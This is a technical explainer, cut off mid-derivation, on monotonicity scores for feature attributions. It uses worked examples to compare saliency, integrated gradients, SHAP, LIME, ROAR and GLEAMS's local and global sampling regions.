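# Monotonicity scores for feature attributions: rank correlation with expected loss, local and global

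## Background: attributions, unknown features and rank correlation

A feature attribution is a number that expresses how much one input of a machine-learning model mattered to one of its predictions. For example, a bank's model might take an applicant's income, debts and age and return a probability of default. An attribution method gives each of these features a number for one applicant, called the explained point. The sign shows whether the feature pushed the output up or down, and the absolute value, or magnitude, shows how strongly. There are dozens of attribution methods, and they often give different numbers for the same prediction.

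Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020) proposed the monotonicity score in *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability* as a test of feature attributions. It assumes that a feature matters to the extent that not knowing its value makes the prediction less precise. The score compares two rankings of the features, one by the magnitude of their attributions and the other by expected loss, which is the average error when one feature takes random values and all others keep their values at the explained point. A score of 1 means that the rankings agree completely, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other.

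### The methods on one small model

For example, the model f(x) = x₁x₂² + 4x₃ − x₄ has four features, and its output at the explained point x* = (3, 1, 2, 5) is 3 + 8 − 5 = 6. Features x₃ and x₄ each have their own term. Features x₁ and x₂ interact, so the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other.

Saliency is the gradient of the output with respect to each feature, or the rate at which the output changes when the feature changes slightly. Here the gradient is (x₂², 2x₁x₂, 4, −1), which equals (1, 6, 4, −1) at x*. A feature can have a saliency near zero because the function is flat at that point, even if a larger change in the feature would change the output substantially. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) list this problem, called saturation, among the method's known failures.

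Input times gradient multiplies each gradient by the feature's value and gives 3, 6, 8 and −5. These add up to 12, but the output at x* is only 6 higher than the output at zero. In general, the attributions add up to this difference only for linear models.

Integrated gradients starts from a baseline x′, a fixed reference value that stands for the absence of a feature's information. The method accumulates the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the explained point:

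IGᵢ = (x*ᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x* − x′)) dα

With a baseline of zeros, x₁ gets 3 ∫ α² dα = 1 and x₂ gets ∫ 6α² dα = 2. The other two get 8 and −5, so the four attributions now sum to exactly 6.

LIME samples points around x*, weights them by closeness, and fits a simple model, often a linear one, to the outputs there. A linear model's coefficients serve as the attributions. If the weighted points are spread symmetrically and independently in each feature around x*, with a variance of 1, the coefficients approach 2, 6, 4 and −1 as the sample grows. With a smaller variance, the first coefficient moves down towards the gradient of 1.

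The Shapley value, usually called SHAP in machine learning, comes from cooperative game theory. It is a feature's average marginal contribution to the prediction over all orders of revealing the features. If hidden features are set to zero, x₁ adds 0 when it is revealed before x₂ and 3 when it is revealed after. Each case occurs in half of the orders, so x₁ and x₂ both get 1.5.

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ |
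|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 1 | 6 | 4 | −1 |
| Input times gradient | 3 | 6 | 8 | −5 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 1 | 2 | 8 | −5 |
| LIME, variance 1 | 2 | 6 | 4 | −1 |
| Shapley value, zero baseline | 1.5 | 1.5 | 8 | −5 |

Partial dependence plots the model's average output against one feature while the other features vary over their distribution, so it gives a curve rather than an attribution. Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) write it in *GRANITE* as F_S(x) = E[F(x_S, X₋S)], where S holds the features of interest and −S the rest. If the four features are independent and uniform between 0 and 6, the partial dependence on x₁ is 12x₁ + 9. Its slope is 12, whereas saliency at x* is 1, because x₂² averages 12 over the range and equals 1 at x*.

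### Why attributions need testing

Input times gradient, integrated gradients and the Shapley value agree on x₃ and x₄ in the table and differ only on the two features that interact. Herbinger and colleagues trace disagreement between methods to how they handle interactions and how they handle dependence between features. They prove more generally that when two methods differ only in how they handle interactions, the whole gap between them consists of interaction terms. In their example, the model contains the term 3X₁X₂, and X₂ is −1 or 1 with equal probability. A method that evaluates X₁ alone gives it zero, because the two cases cancel, while a method that evaluates X₁ with every other feature present gives it 3x₁x₂.

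A change of baseline can have the same effect within a single method. For the model x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1), Sarpong and Commey compute integrated gradients of ½ and ½ from the baseline (0, 0), but 0 and 1 from the baseline (1, 0). Both results are correct because each compares the point with a different baseline.

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used several attribution methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. The researchers then ran six methods on models for four datasets. For a neural network that predicts criminal-risk scores from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on multiple data points, so the features one method ranked high tended to rank low for the other. The researchers also asked practitioners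 how they settle such disagreements. In 86% of the responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know.

*GLEAMS* (2024), a paper on joining local and global explanations, notes that a ground truth is rarely available for a given model. Attributions can therefore rarely be checked against the features' true importance. The difficulty seems to go beyond missing information, because the formula of the small model above is fully known and still does not determine whether x₂ should receive 6, 2 or 1.5.

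Researchers have therefore devised indirect tests of faithfulness, which *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines as the extent to which an explanation accurately reflects the model's behaviour for a particular input. These tests can also give conflicting results. The paper compares three common tests: how well the attributions predict changes in the output, how much of the prediction remains with the selected features alone, and how much is lost without them. For any two of the three, there are cases where they rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order. A result on one test is thus evidence about faithfulness as that test defines it, so interpreting the result requires knowing what the test computes.

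### Spearman's rank correlation

The attributions in the table do not share a unit. Saliency and LIME give output per unit of the feature, and the other three methods give amounts of output. Real comparisons have the same problem. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), SHAP values are in units of probability and LIME coefficients are per standard deviation of the training data, so the study compares magnitudes only after normalising them and otherwise relies on ranks. Of the 25 practitioners Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 24 considered the raw values of different methods not directly comparable.

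Ranks remove the unit. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation of two lists is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations, and it measures how closely the pairs of values follow a straight line. Spearman's correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. It equals 1 whenever the second list rises with the first, whether along a line or along any curve. For N items without ties it reduces to

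ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (N(N² − 1)),

where d is the difference between an item's two ranks.

For example, suppose each feature of the small model in turn takes values uniformly between 0 and 6, and the error is the squared difference from the original output of 6. The ranks below run from the smallest value to the largest.

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude of input times gradient | 3 | 6 | 8 | 5 |
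| Rank | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Expected loss | 3 | 2,125.8 | 64 | 7 |
| Rank | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Difference d | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. The top two features are swapped between the two lists, and the rest are in the same order. The expected loss of x₂ is more than thirty times that of x₃, but this doesn't affect ρ because ranks keep only the order.

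Tied items each receive the average of the places they occupy. The saliency magnitudes are 1, 6, 4 and 1, so x₁ and x₄ fill places 1 and 2 and both receive rank 1.5. With ties, the short formula is no longer exact. It gives 0.95 here, while the Pearson correlation of the ranks, which is still the definition, gives 0.949. The difference is tiny here but can grow with the number of ties, and ties are common because many methods give exactly zero to every feature that a model ignores.

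### Other tests called monotonicity

Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, complain that papers on explanation use the same term for different quantities. "Monotonicity" is one such term, so a monotonicity score in a software library may not be a Spearman correlation.

*BEExAI* (2024), a benchmark for explanation methods, measures monotonicity by adding features to the input one at a time. The score is the proportion of features that bring a better marginal improvement than a less important feature, and its ideal value is 1. In *XAI_EVALS* (2025), a Python package, Seth, Rathore and colleagues use the share of pairs of neighbouring attributions that have the same sign. They say this checks that attributions move with the model's output, but the printed formula contains no model output. The score also depends on the order of the columns. For example, the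 integrated gradients 1, 2, 8 and −5 score 2/3, but they would score 1/3 if x₄ were the second column.

The monotonicity axioms in the literature on Shapley values are requirements on an attribution method, not scores for an explanation. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) includes Strong Monotonicity, which compares two models whose outputs never fall as a given feature rises. If the second model responds to that feature at least as steeply as the first at every point, the method must give the feature an attribution at least as large in magnitude for the second model. Other axioms assume that the model itself respects a monotonic relation. In an example from *Can I Trust the Explanations?* (2023), a model gives mathematics scores more importance than verbal scores, so for a student with equal scores in both, mathematics should receive the larger attribution.

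Two tests are direct forerunners of the Spearman score. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, removed features, measured how far the probability of the predicted class dropped, and correlated the drops with the attributions. Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, included a version of this faithfulness correlation in AIX360, IBM's explanation toolkit, alongside a test already called monotonicity.

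Arya and colleagues credit that second test to *Generating Contrastive Explanations with Monotonic Attribute Functions* (2019), by Luss, Chen and colleagues. The test starts with every feature at its baseline, then restores the features with positive attributions to their actual values, from least to most important, and checks whether the probability of the class keeps rising. According to AIX360's *Metrics* documentation, the result is True or False. The test can be easy to pass. In the small model, with its output in place of a probability, restoring x₁, x₂ and x₃ in any order never lowers the output, so every ranking of the three passes.

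Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez call this test perhaps the closest to their own proposals and name two differences. Arya and colleagues measure a drop in probability, whereas the Spearman score measures how uncertain the prediction becomes. The Spearman score also works for models that predict a quantity instead of a class, because the user chooses the loss.

One attribution method can score higher than another when features are set to zero, but lower when they are treated as unknown. In the small model, setting each feature to zero in turn lowers the output by 3, 3, 8 and −5. Against these drops, the toolkit's version of the faithfulness correlation, a Pearson correlation with signs included, is 0.99 for the Shapley values and 0.71 for saliency. The Spearman correlation with the expected losses above is 0.11 for the Shapley values and 0.95 for saliency. Most of the reversal comes from x₂.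 Setting it to zero lowers the output by 3, the same as for x₁, but if x₂ could lie anywhere between 0 and 6, the output could be as high as 111.

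## The view that importance is the loss from not knowing a feature

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez state the assumption behind their score in a strong form: a feature's importance should be proportional to the imprecision caused by not knowing its value. In the bank example, an applicant's income matters to the extent that someone who knew the applicant's debts and age, but not the income, would misjudge the model's output.

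They study the model, and they separate this from studying the data, meaning the unknown process that produced the inputs and outcomes. They later use this distinction to argue against a rival test. They want the score to make user studies cheaper by helping researchers choose a few explanations to show to people, but they do not want it to replace those studies.

### The computation

Let y* = f(x*) be the prediction at the explained point, and let aᵢ be the attribution of feature i. If every feature except i keeps its value in x*, the model becomes a function of one variable, fᵢ. The assumption then reads (their Equation 1):

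|aᵢ| ∝ E[l(y*, fᵢ)] = ∫ l(y*, fᵢ(xᵢ)) p(xᵢ) dxᵢ

Here l is a loss, such as the squared difference, and p is the sampling distribution, which may or may not depend on the values of the other features. The integral is the expected loss of feature i.

Taken literally, the equation requires a feature with twice the expected loss to have twice the attribution. The monotonicity score, Metric 2.3 in the paper, tests only whether attribution and expected loss rank the features in the same order. Shanklin and colleagues distinguish between interpreting attributions as predictions of how much the output changes when a feature changes and interpreting them only as a ranking of the features.

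The computation has six steps:

1. Run the model at the explained point to get y*.
2. Choose a feature and hold all the others at their values in x*.
3. Draw a value for the chosen feature from the sampling distribution, run the model again, and compute the loss between y* and the new output.
4. Repeat the third step many times and average the losses. The average estimates the feature's expected loss, eᵢ.
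5. Do the same for every other feature, starting from x* each time.
6. Rank the features by |aᵢ| and by eᵢ, and compute Spearman's correlation between the two rankings.

With N features and n draws for each, the procedure takes Nn + 1 runs of the model, so 25 features and 1,000 draws take 25,001 runs. Only the last step uses the attributions, so one set of expected losses can score any number of methods at the same point. The procedure needs only the model's outputs, not a list of truly important features.

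### Spread and offset

For squared loss, the expected loss splits into two parts. Write Y = fᵢ(Xᵢ) for the output when feature i takes a random value, and m for the mean of Y. Then Y − y* = (Y − m) + (m − y*). Squaring this and averaging over the draws gives

eᵢ = Var(Y) + (m − y*)²

because the remaining term, 2(m − y*)E[Y − m], is zero. The variance measures how widely the predictions scatter when the feature is unknown. The squared offset measures how far the average of those predictions lies from the original one.

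The offset makes a feature count for more when its value is unusual. In the small model f(x) = x₁x₂² + 4x₃ − x₄ from the previous section, x₁ and x₄ both have a slope of size 1 at the explained point (3, 1, 2, 5). A uniform draw between 0 and 6 has mean 3 and variance 3. The value of x₁ is exactly 3, so its expected loss is just the variance, 3. The value of x₄ is 5, which is 2 away from the mean, so its expected loss is 3 + 2² = 7. In general, a feature that enters the model linearly with slope b has

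eᵢ = b²[Var(Xᵢ) + (E[Xᵢ] − x*ᵢ)²].

This seems to fit the view that importance is the loss from not knowing a value. If an applicant has exceptionally high debts, a guess based on ordinary debts will be further off than it would be for a typical applicant.

The variance alone is already used as a measure of importance. For models that add up separate functions of single features, Arya and colleagues' toolkit orders the features by the variance of each function over the data. This measure is for the whole model, so there is no explained point and therefore no offset.

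### A function with a known formula

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez first tried the score on a function whose formula they could inspect:

f(x) = ⅔ exp(x₀ + x₁) − x₃ sin(x₂) + x₂

The function has six inputs between 0 and 1, but its formula does not use x₄ or x₅. At the point (0.24, 0.48, 0.56, 0.99, 0.68, 0.86), saliency scored 0.99, input times gradient 0.82 and integrated gradients 0.59. Random attributions, included as a check, scored 0.12.

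A recomputation with squared loss and uniform draws between 0 and 1 gives the following expected losses.

| | x₀ | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ and x₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.281 | 0.174 | 0.0023 | 0.024 | 0 |
| Squared offset | 0.232 | 0.0075 | 0.0001 | 0.068 | 0 |
| Expected loss | 0.513 | 0.181 | 0.0024 | 0.091 | 0 |

The next table compares the attribution magnitudes with these losses and gives ranks, from smallest to largest, in brackets. Integrated gradients here uses a baseline of zeros.

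| | x₀ | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ and x₅ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 0.513 (6) | 0.181 (5) | 0.0024 (3) | 0.091 (4) | 0 (1.5 each) | |
| Saliency | 1.370 (5.5) | 1.370 (5.5) | 0.161 (3) | 0.531 (4) | 0 (1.5 each) | 0.985 |
| Input times gradient | 0.329 (4) | 0.657 (6) | 0.090 (3) | 0.526 (5) | 0 (1.5 each) | 0.824 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.234 (3) | 0.469 (6) | 0.304 (5) | 0.270 (4) | 0 (1.5 each) | 0.588 |

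The recomputed scores match the published ones when rounded to two decimals. This does not prove that the original experiment used squared loss, because the absolute difference would rank the features in the same order.

Saliency puts no pair of features in the wrong order and misses a perfect score only because it ties x₀ and x₁. The formula contains them only as a sum, so their gradients are equal at every point and they share rank 5.5. Their expected losses differ because the sum covers a different range in each case. When x₀ is unknown, x₁ stays at 0.48 and the sum can lie anywhere from 0.48 to 1.48. When x₁ is unknown, x₀ stays at 0.24 and the sum ranges from 0.24 to 1.24, where the exponential is less steep. The squared deviations of the ranks from their mean add up to 17 for the losses and 16.5 for saliency, and the products of the deviations add up to 16.5, so the correlation is 16.5/√(17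 × 16.5) = 0.985.

Input times gradient ranks x₀ below x₃, because it multiplies the steep gradient of x₀ by a small value, 0.24. Integrated gradients ranks x₀ below both x₂ and x₃. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez call this ranking incorrect. They argue that the exponential term contributes more than the other terms over the given range, so not knowing x₀ would leave more uncertainty about the output. The expected loss of x₀ is more than 200 times that of x₂ and more than five times that of x₃, which supports their claim about uncertainty.

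Integrated gradients produces its ranking because the last two terms, −x₃ sin(x₂) + x₂, nearly cancel, summing to only 0.034 at the explained point. The method splits this sum into two much larger attributions of opposite sign, 0.304 for x₂ and −0.270 for x₃. Redrawing only x₂ leaves x₃ at 0.99, so the terms still nearly cancel and the output hardly changes.

The two unused inputs raise the scores considerably because all three methods correctly give them zero, which adds agreement at the bottom of the ranking. Over the four inputs the function uses, the scores would be 0.95 for saliency, 0.4 for input times gradient and −0.4 for integrated gradients.

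The experiment shows that the score can detect a ranking that conflicts with the assumption about importance, and that it puts random numbers last. The experiment can't show that the assumption is right, because the assumption itself is the reason for calling the integrated gradients incorrect.

### Companion metrics

The paper pairs the monotonicity score with a count called non-sensitivity, which is the number of features for which either the attribution or the expected loss is zero, but not both. The best value is 0. In the experiment above, the random attributions scored 2 because they were nonzero for both unused inputs, while the three real methods scored 0.

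Non-sensitivity requires a loss that is zero when the prediction stays the same. Squared error has this property, but cross-entropy, which the paper mentions as a possible loss, generally does not. For example, a prediction of 80% for one class and 20% for the other has a cross-entropy of about 0.50 with itself, so even features that the model ignores would have a positive expected loss. Subtracting this constant from every feature's expected loss gives ignored features a value of zero and doesn't change the ranking used for the monotonicity score.

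A harder problem is that a zero expected loss does not necessarily mean that the model ignores a feature. Suppose a model outputs the larger of two inputs, both inputs equal 1, and an unknown input is 0 or 1 with equal probability. If either input becomes unknown, the other keeps the output at 1, so both expected losses are zero. If both become unknown together, the output is 0 in a quarter of cases. The Shapley value with a baseline of zeros gives each input 0.5, which seems reasonable, but its non-sensitivity is 2, as bad as that of the random attributions above. The monotonicity score is undefined here because identical losses have no ranking to correlate.

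*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar problem in images. Removing a random set of pixels loses very little information if the surrounding pixels remain, so the paper's method removes whole squares instead.

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez acknowledge that the monotonicity score and non-sensitivity assess features only one at a time. To account for interactions, they propose effective complexity. They hold the k features with the largest attributions at their actual values, redraw all the others together, and find the smallest k for which the expected loss falls below a chosen tolerance. A low value means that a few features nearly determine the prediction. They consider an explanation with a low value simpler, and also broader because it applies to more inputs. Subhash and colleagues list effective complexity among measures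 of complexity and the monotonicity score among measures of faithfulness.

On the test function, effective complexity was 3 for saliency and input times gradient, 4 for integrated gradients and 6 for the random attributions. With squared loss, any tolerance between 0.0024 and 0.106 gives the same values for the three real methods. Saliency and input times gradient both rank x₀, x₁ and x₃ as their top three, so x₂ is the only input that matters left to redraw, and redrawing it gives a loss of 0.0024. For saliency, redrawing x₃ as well would raise the loss to 0.106. Integrated gradients ranks x₀ fourth, and redrawing x₀ alone gives a loss of 0.513, so all four inputs must stay fixed.

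The paper explains why x₂ is dispensable by approximating −0.99 sin(x₂) + x₂ as 0.01x₂. The approximation is poor near the top of the range, where the expression reaches 0.167 instead of 0.01. The conclusion still holds because the average squared change in the output is tiny.

### One news text

The second experiment used a neural network that assigns news texts from the AG News corpus to topics, with an accuracy of 89% on test data. The features were the words of a single excerpt, about men accused of plotting a coup in Equatorial Guinea. All three methods gave non-zero attributions to 25 words, and all had a non-sensitivity of 0. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez report these results:

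| Method | Monotonicity score | Effective complexity | Share of texts that kept their class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.00 | 17 | 0.77 |
| Input times gradient | 0.35 | 13 | 0.75 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.20 | 6 | 0.76 |

The last column comes from a perturbation test. For each method, the researchers kept the number of top words given by its effective complexity and replaced the others with random words from the corpus. They then counted how often the network's predicted topic stayed the same. Integrated gradients did about as well with only 6 of the 25 words kept as saliency did with 17.

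Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez conclude that integrated gradients found the most important group of words for this text but did not accurately estimate the importance of each individual word. Both can be true if several words point to the same topic. The network's output may then barely change when any one of them is removed, although it would change if all of them were removed. The expected loss of each word is therefore small, as in the model that outputs the larger of two inputs.

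The perturbation test adds less support than it might seem to, because effective complexity already chooses the number of words so that randomly replacing the rest causes little loss on average. This would explain why the three methods kept the topic about equally often. The informative difference is in the number of words chosen for each method, which was 6, 13 and 17.

The monotonicity scores are also hard to generalise from. Saliency had the best score on the test function and the worst on the news text, where its ranking did not correlate with the expected losses. Even the highest score on the text, 0.35, is low, and with 25 words it may not differ from chance. One excerpt cannot establish which method suits text better, but the reversal suggests that a method's score on one model is weak evidence of its score on another.

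### Why not use an existing test?

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez distinguish uncertainty from a drop in probability, which is what the AIX360 test measures. The distinction matters when a feature can move the output both ways. Suppose a model gives a class a probability of 0.6, and changing a feature's value would move it to 0.3 or 0.9 with equal chance. The average drop is zero, but the expected squared loss is 0.09. A test with a single replacement value would register a drop or a rise, depending on the value it used.

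They also argue that a test should examine the model that the attributions explain, and they object to ROAR ("remove and retrain") on this ground. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) developed ROAR for images in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. It replaces the pixels that an attribution method ranks highest with the average colour, in both the training and the test images, and then trains a new network on the altered images. Under ROAR, a larger drop in accuracy indicates better attributions.

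Hooker and colleagues retrain the network on altered images because it may otherwise fail on them simply from never having seen any like them. When they replaced 90% of the pixels at random in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the original network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a network trained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the fall therefore came from the images being unfamiliar rather than from the lost information.

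Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez reply that retraining a model provides little information about how the original reached its decisions. If a feature that the original model relied on is strongly correlated with another, the retrained model can use that one instead and perform just as well. They conclude that ROAR measures the information in the data rather than the fidelity of the attributions. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the model they evaluate is not the one that produced the attributions, and that accuracy may not fall until every redundant copy of a feature is removed. But they argue that if accuracy does fall, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model too.

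An experiment by Hooker and colleagues illustrates the disagreement. They generated data with 16 features, of which only four carried information about the label, and fitted a linear model. They then removed features in the worst possible order, with the 12 uninformative ones first. Accuracy fell quickly if they didn't retrain the model, but if they did, it didn't fall until they began removing the informative features. They take this as a success for ROAR, because it exposed the bad ranking.

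However, all 16 features in that experiment share a common source of noise. A linear model can benefit from giving weight to the uninformative features because it can use them to subtract this noise from the informative ones. The quick fall without retraining reflects this dependence. ROAR is right that these features carry no information about the label by themselves, but Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez are concerned with whether the original model uses them, which it does.

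Later work on ROAR supports their doubts. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) blurred attribution maps without using the model or the images, so the blurring could not add information about the model. Yet a Gaussian blur improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, apparently because blurred maps lead ROAR to remove connected patches, which destroys more of an image than removing scattered pixels. On a dataset of bird photographs, removing a random block covering half of each image reduced the retrained network's accuracy to 28%, compared with 71% when half the pixels were removed individually at random.

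Song and colleagues also prove the point with a small example. The data are two random bits, and the label equals the first. An attribution map that always marks the first bit gets the best possible ROAR result, because removing that bit leaves nothing to predict the label from. But the map would be the same whichever bit the model used, so it contains no information about the model.

The original reason for retraining still applies. The monotonicity score also runs the original model on altered inputs, and some of these may be unlike anything in its training data. Changing one feature at a time alters an input much less than replacing 90% of an image does, but it can still produce unrealistic combinations of values.

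Sensitivity-n, a criterion that Ancona and colleagues proposed in 2017, faces a different objection. It requires the attributions of any n features to sum to the change in output from setting those features to their baseline values. In the small model, setting x₁, x₂ or both to zero lowers the output by 3. Sensitivity-1 therefore requires each attribution to be 3, while sensitivity-2 requires them to sum to 3, so no attributions can satisfy both.

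Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez grant that the model behaves linearly if all methods satisfy the criterion for every n, but they find it unclear how to use the criterion to compare explanations. Their objection is strongest when the criterion is treated as a yes-or-no requirement. Subhash and colleagues note that deviations from it can serve as a measure, and Yeh and colleagues describe how Ancona's group correlated the summed attributions with the changes in output. Such a correlation gives each explanation a score, although it still depends on a baseline.

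Dependence on a baseline is also the complaint about infidelity, the measure that Yeh and colleagues introduced. It is the expected squared difference between the change that the attributions predict and the change that actually occurs:

INFD = E[(I·a − (f(x*) − f(x* − I)))²]

Here I is a random perturbation of the input, and I·a is the sum of each feature's perturbation times its attribution. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez observe that many attribution methods are optimal for this measure under some choice of perturbation. For example, the gradient is optimal for very small changes to single features, and the Shapley value is optimal for a particular distribution over groups of features. They also say that infidelity requires baselines, which they consider unnecessary in general.

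This last objection is overstated. Infidelity is defined over a distribution of perturbations, and moving to a fixed baseline is only one of the options Yeh and colleagues list. Others include a baseline with random noise and a baseline that takes many possible values. Infidelity can also use the same draws as the monotonicity score, with one feature redrawn at a time.

Different attributions would still score best on the two measures, because infidelity in this form measures how accurately attributions give rates of change, while the monotonicity score measures how well they match the order of the total losses. If the features of the small model are redrawn between 0 and 6, the attributions with the lowest infidelity are 1, 17.1, 4 and −1. x₁ and x₄ have attributions of the same magnitude because their effects per unit are equal in size, but their expected losses are 3 and 7.

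To use the monotonicity score, the user has to choose the sampling distribution p for a missing feature instead of a single value to represent it. This choice determines how far the unknown value may lie from the actual one.

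## The view that the sampling region must match the explanation: local and global scores

A feature can have a small effect near one person's value and a large effect elsewhere. *Meaningful Insights* (Visani, 2023) describes a model that predicts the risk of death from clinical measurements. According to LIME, one more year of age would raise the predicted risk of a 49-year-old woman by 0.79 points and that of a 65-year-old man by 3.56 points.

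Suppose the monotonicity score for the woman's explanation is computed by drawing her age uniformly between 0 and 120. The expected loss then depends mostly on the model's behavior at ages far from 49, whereas the attribution describes its behavior at ages close to 49. A low score might only mean that the test and the explanation cover different ages. On this view, the sampling region (the range of values the unknown feature can take) should match the region the explanation describes.

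In *GLEAMS*, Visani, Stanzione and Garreau applied this idea when they evaluated their explanation method of the same name. They report a local monotonicity score, computed by sampling each feature from a limited region around the explained point, and a global one, computed by sampling each feature from its whole range.

### How GLEAMS divides the input space

LIME gives nearby points more weight than distant ones, but it doesn't state where its explanation stops being valid. GLEAMS divides the input space into boxes and fits a separate linear model in each, so every explanation has a known boundary. It works as follows:

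1. Give each feature j a range from aⱼ to bⱼ, taken from the training data or set by the user. Together the ranges form one large box.
2. Spread points evenly through the box and run the model at each of them. GLEAMS uses a Sobol sequence, which leaves fewer gaps and clusters than random sampling.
3. Fit a linear regression to the outputs in the box.
4. Stop if the regression explains more than 95% of the variance of the outputs, or if the box has too few points to divide.
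5. Otherwise, cut the box in two at one value of one feature, and repeat from step 3 in each part.

To choose the cut, GLEAMS sorts the points by one feature and keeps a running total of the regression's errors, each multiplied by the point's feature values. The total starts and ends at zero. The points on one side of a cut deviate most from the regression for the whole box where the total is furthest from zero. GLEAMS repeats this for every feature and cuts at the largest deviation. Stanzione notes in *Developing a New Approach for Machine Learning Explainability* that this takes less computation than fitting two new regressions for every possible cut.

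To explain a prediction, GLEAMS finds the box that contains the point and returns the coefficients of that box's regression as attributions. It does not run the model again, whereas LIME runs the model on 5,000 new points for each explanation.

GLEAMS also gives each feature an importance for the model as a whole. This is the average size of its coefficient over all boxes, weighted by volume:

Iⱼ = Σ V(R) |βⱼᴿ| / V(X)

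Here βⱼᴿ is the coefficient of feature j in box R, V(R) is the volume of that box, and V(X) is the volume of the whole input space.

### The two variants

Both variants use squared loss and sample feature j uniformly. The range is ℓⱼ to rⱼ for local monotonicity, where ℓⱼ and rⱼ are the limits of the box that contains the explained point, and aⱼ to bⱼ for global monotonicity. Visani defines the local variant for any neighbourhood of the explained point, so the boxes are only one option.

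"Global" refers only to the range from which a feature is redrawn. All other features keep their values at the explained point, so the score still applies only to that point. In the small model f(x) = x₁x₂² + 4x₃ − x₄, drawing x₁ between 0 and 6 gives an expected loss of 3 at the explained point (3, 1, 2, 5). If x₂ were 2 instead of 1, the same draws would give 48. A high global score therefore doesn't show that the attributions describe the model as a whole.

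### What a small region rewards

With a small region, it is possible to work out which method will score best. Let feature i be uniform between x*ᵢ − h and x*ᵢ + h, and let g be the gradient of the output with respect to it at the explained point. If h is small, changing the feature by t changes the output by about gt. The squared loss is then about g²t², and t² averages h²/3 over the interval, so

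eᵢ ≈ g²h²/3.

If h is the same for all features, ranking them by expected loss gives the same order as ranking them by gradient size, which is how saliency ranks them. Saliency therefore scores 1, ties aside, for any smooth model whose gradients are not all equal in size. This perfect score results from the choice of region and doesn't measure whether saliency is useful.

Equal intervals make sense only if the features have comparable units. In the bank example, an interval of one unit either way would mean one euro for income and one year for age. If the widths differ, the expected losses rank features by gradient times width. This product stays the same when the unit changes. For example, measuring income in thousands of euros multiplies its gradient by 1,000 and divides its interval width by 1,000.

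The test function of Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez from the previous section shows the effect of the sampling region. The table compares the scores for the whole range with two recomputations, again using squared loss and uniform draws.

| Region for each feature | Saliency | Input times gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole range, 0 to 1 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| Small equal intervals around the explained point | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
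| From 0 to the feature's actual value | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.82 |

The second row uses h = 0.01, because x₃ is 0.99 and a wider interval would extend beyond the function's domain. Saliency's score rises from 0.99 to 1 because the losses of x₀ and x₁ are now tied, as their gradients are.

In the last row, each feature's sampling region is as wide as the feature's value, so gradient times width equals input times gradient. Input times gradient now scores 1.00 and overtakes saliency. Integrated gradients also has its highest score here. With a baseline of zeros, it describes the change from 0 to the actual value, which is the range these draws cover.

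These results support the view that a test should cover the region an explanation describes. They also show that a researcher who is free to choose the region can influence which method scores best.

A small region does not work for every model. XGBoost, which GLEAMS explains in the experiment below, adds up many small decision trees, so its output is flat between sudden steps. A very small interval usually contains no step for any feature, which makes all the expected losses zero and the score undefined. The region has to be wide enough to include some steps.

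### When the region is a box

The explained point can lie anywhere in a GLEAMS box, not only in the middle. If the model is linear inside the box, with slope β for a feature and box width w along it, the variance and squared offset from the previous section add up to

e = β²(w²/12 + d²),

where d is the distance from the explained point to the middle of the box along that feature. The expected loss is w²β²/12 in the middle and four times as large at the edge.

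This creates a problem for GLEAMS itself, because its attributions are the coefficients β without the widths. Suppose a model equals 3x₁ + x₂ inside a box that is 0.1 wide for x₁ and 1 wide for x₂. For a point in the middle, the expected losses are 0.0075 for x₁ and 0.083 for x₂. GLEAMS would describe the model perfectly with coefficients 3 and 1, but its local monotonicity score would be −1. Multiplying each coefficient by the width of the box for that feature would correct the order.

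The *GLEAMS* paper doesn't mention such a correction. Stanzione describes the software for the method's forerunner, where the function for local explanations returns each variable's coefficient, and doesn't mention box widths either. The researchers may at least have put the features on a common scale. Visani shows an explanation of a house price in which the five largest coefficients lie between about −0.4 and 0.6, which would be implausibly small for prices in dollars and areas in square feet. A common scale removes differences in units, but boxes still have unequal widths wherever GLEAMS has cut one feature more often than another.

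### What the whole range rewards

Averaging the global expected loss over many explained points gives a known quantity from sensitivity analysis, the study of how a model's inputs contribute to variation in its output. Suppose the features are independent and the explained points follow the same distribution as the draws. For any fixed values of the other features, the original output and the new one are then two independent draws from the same distribution. Their squared difference is on average twice the variance, so

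E[eᵢ] = 2 E[Var(f(X) | X₋ᵢ)],

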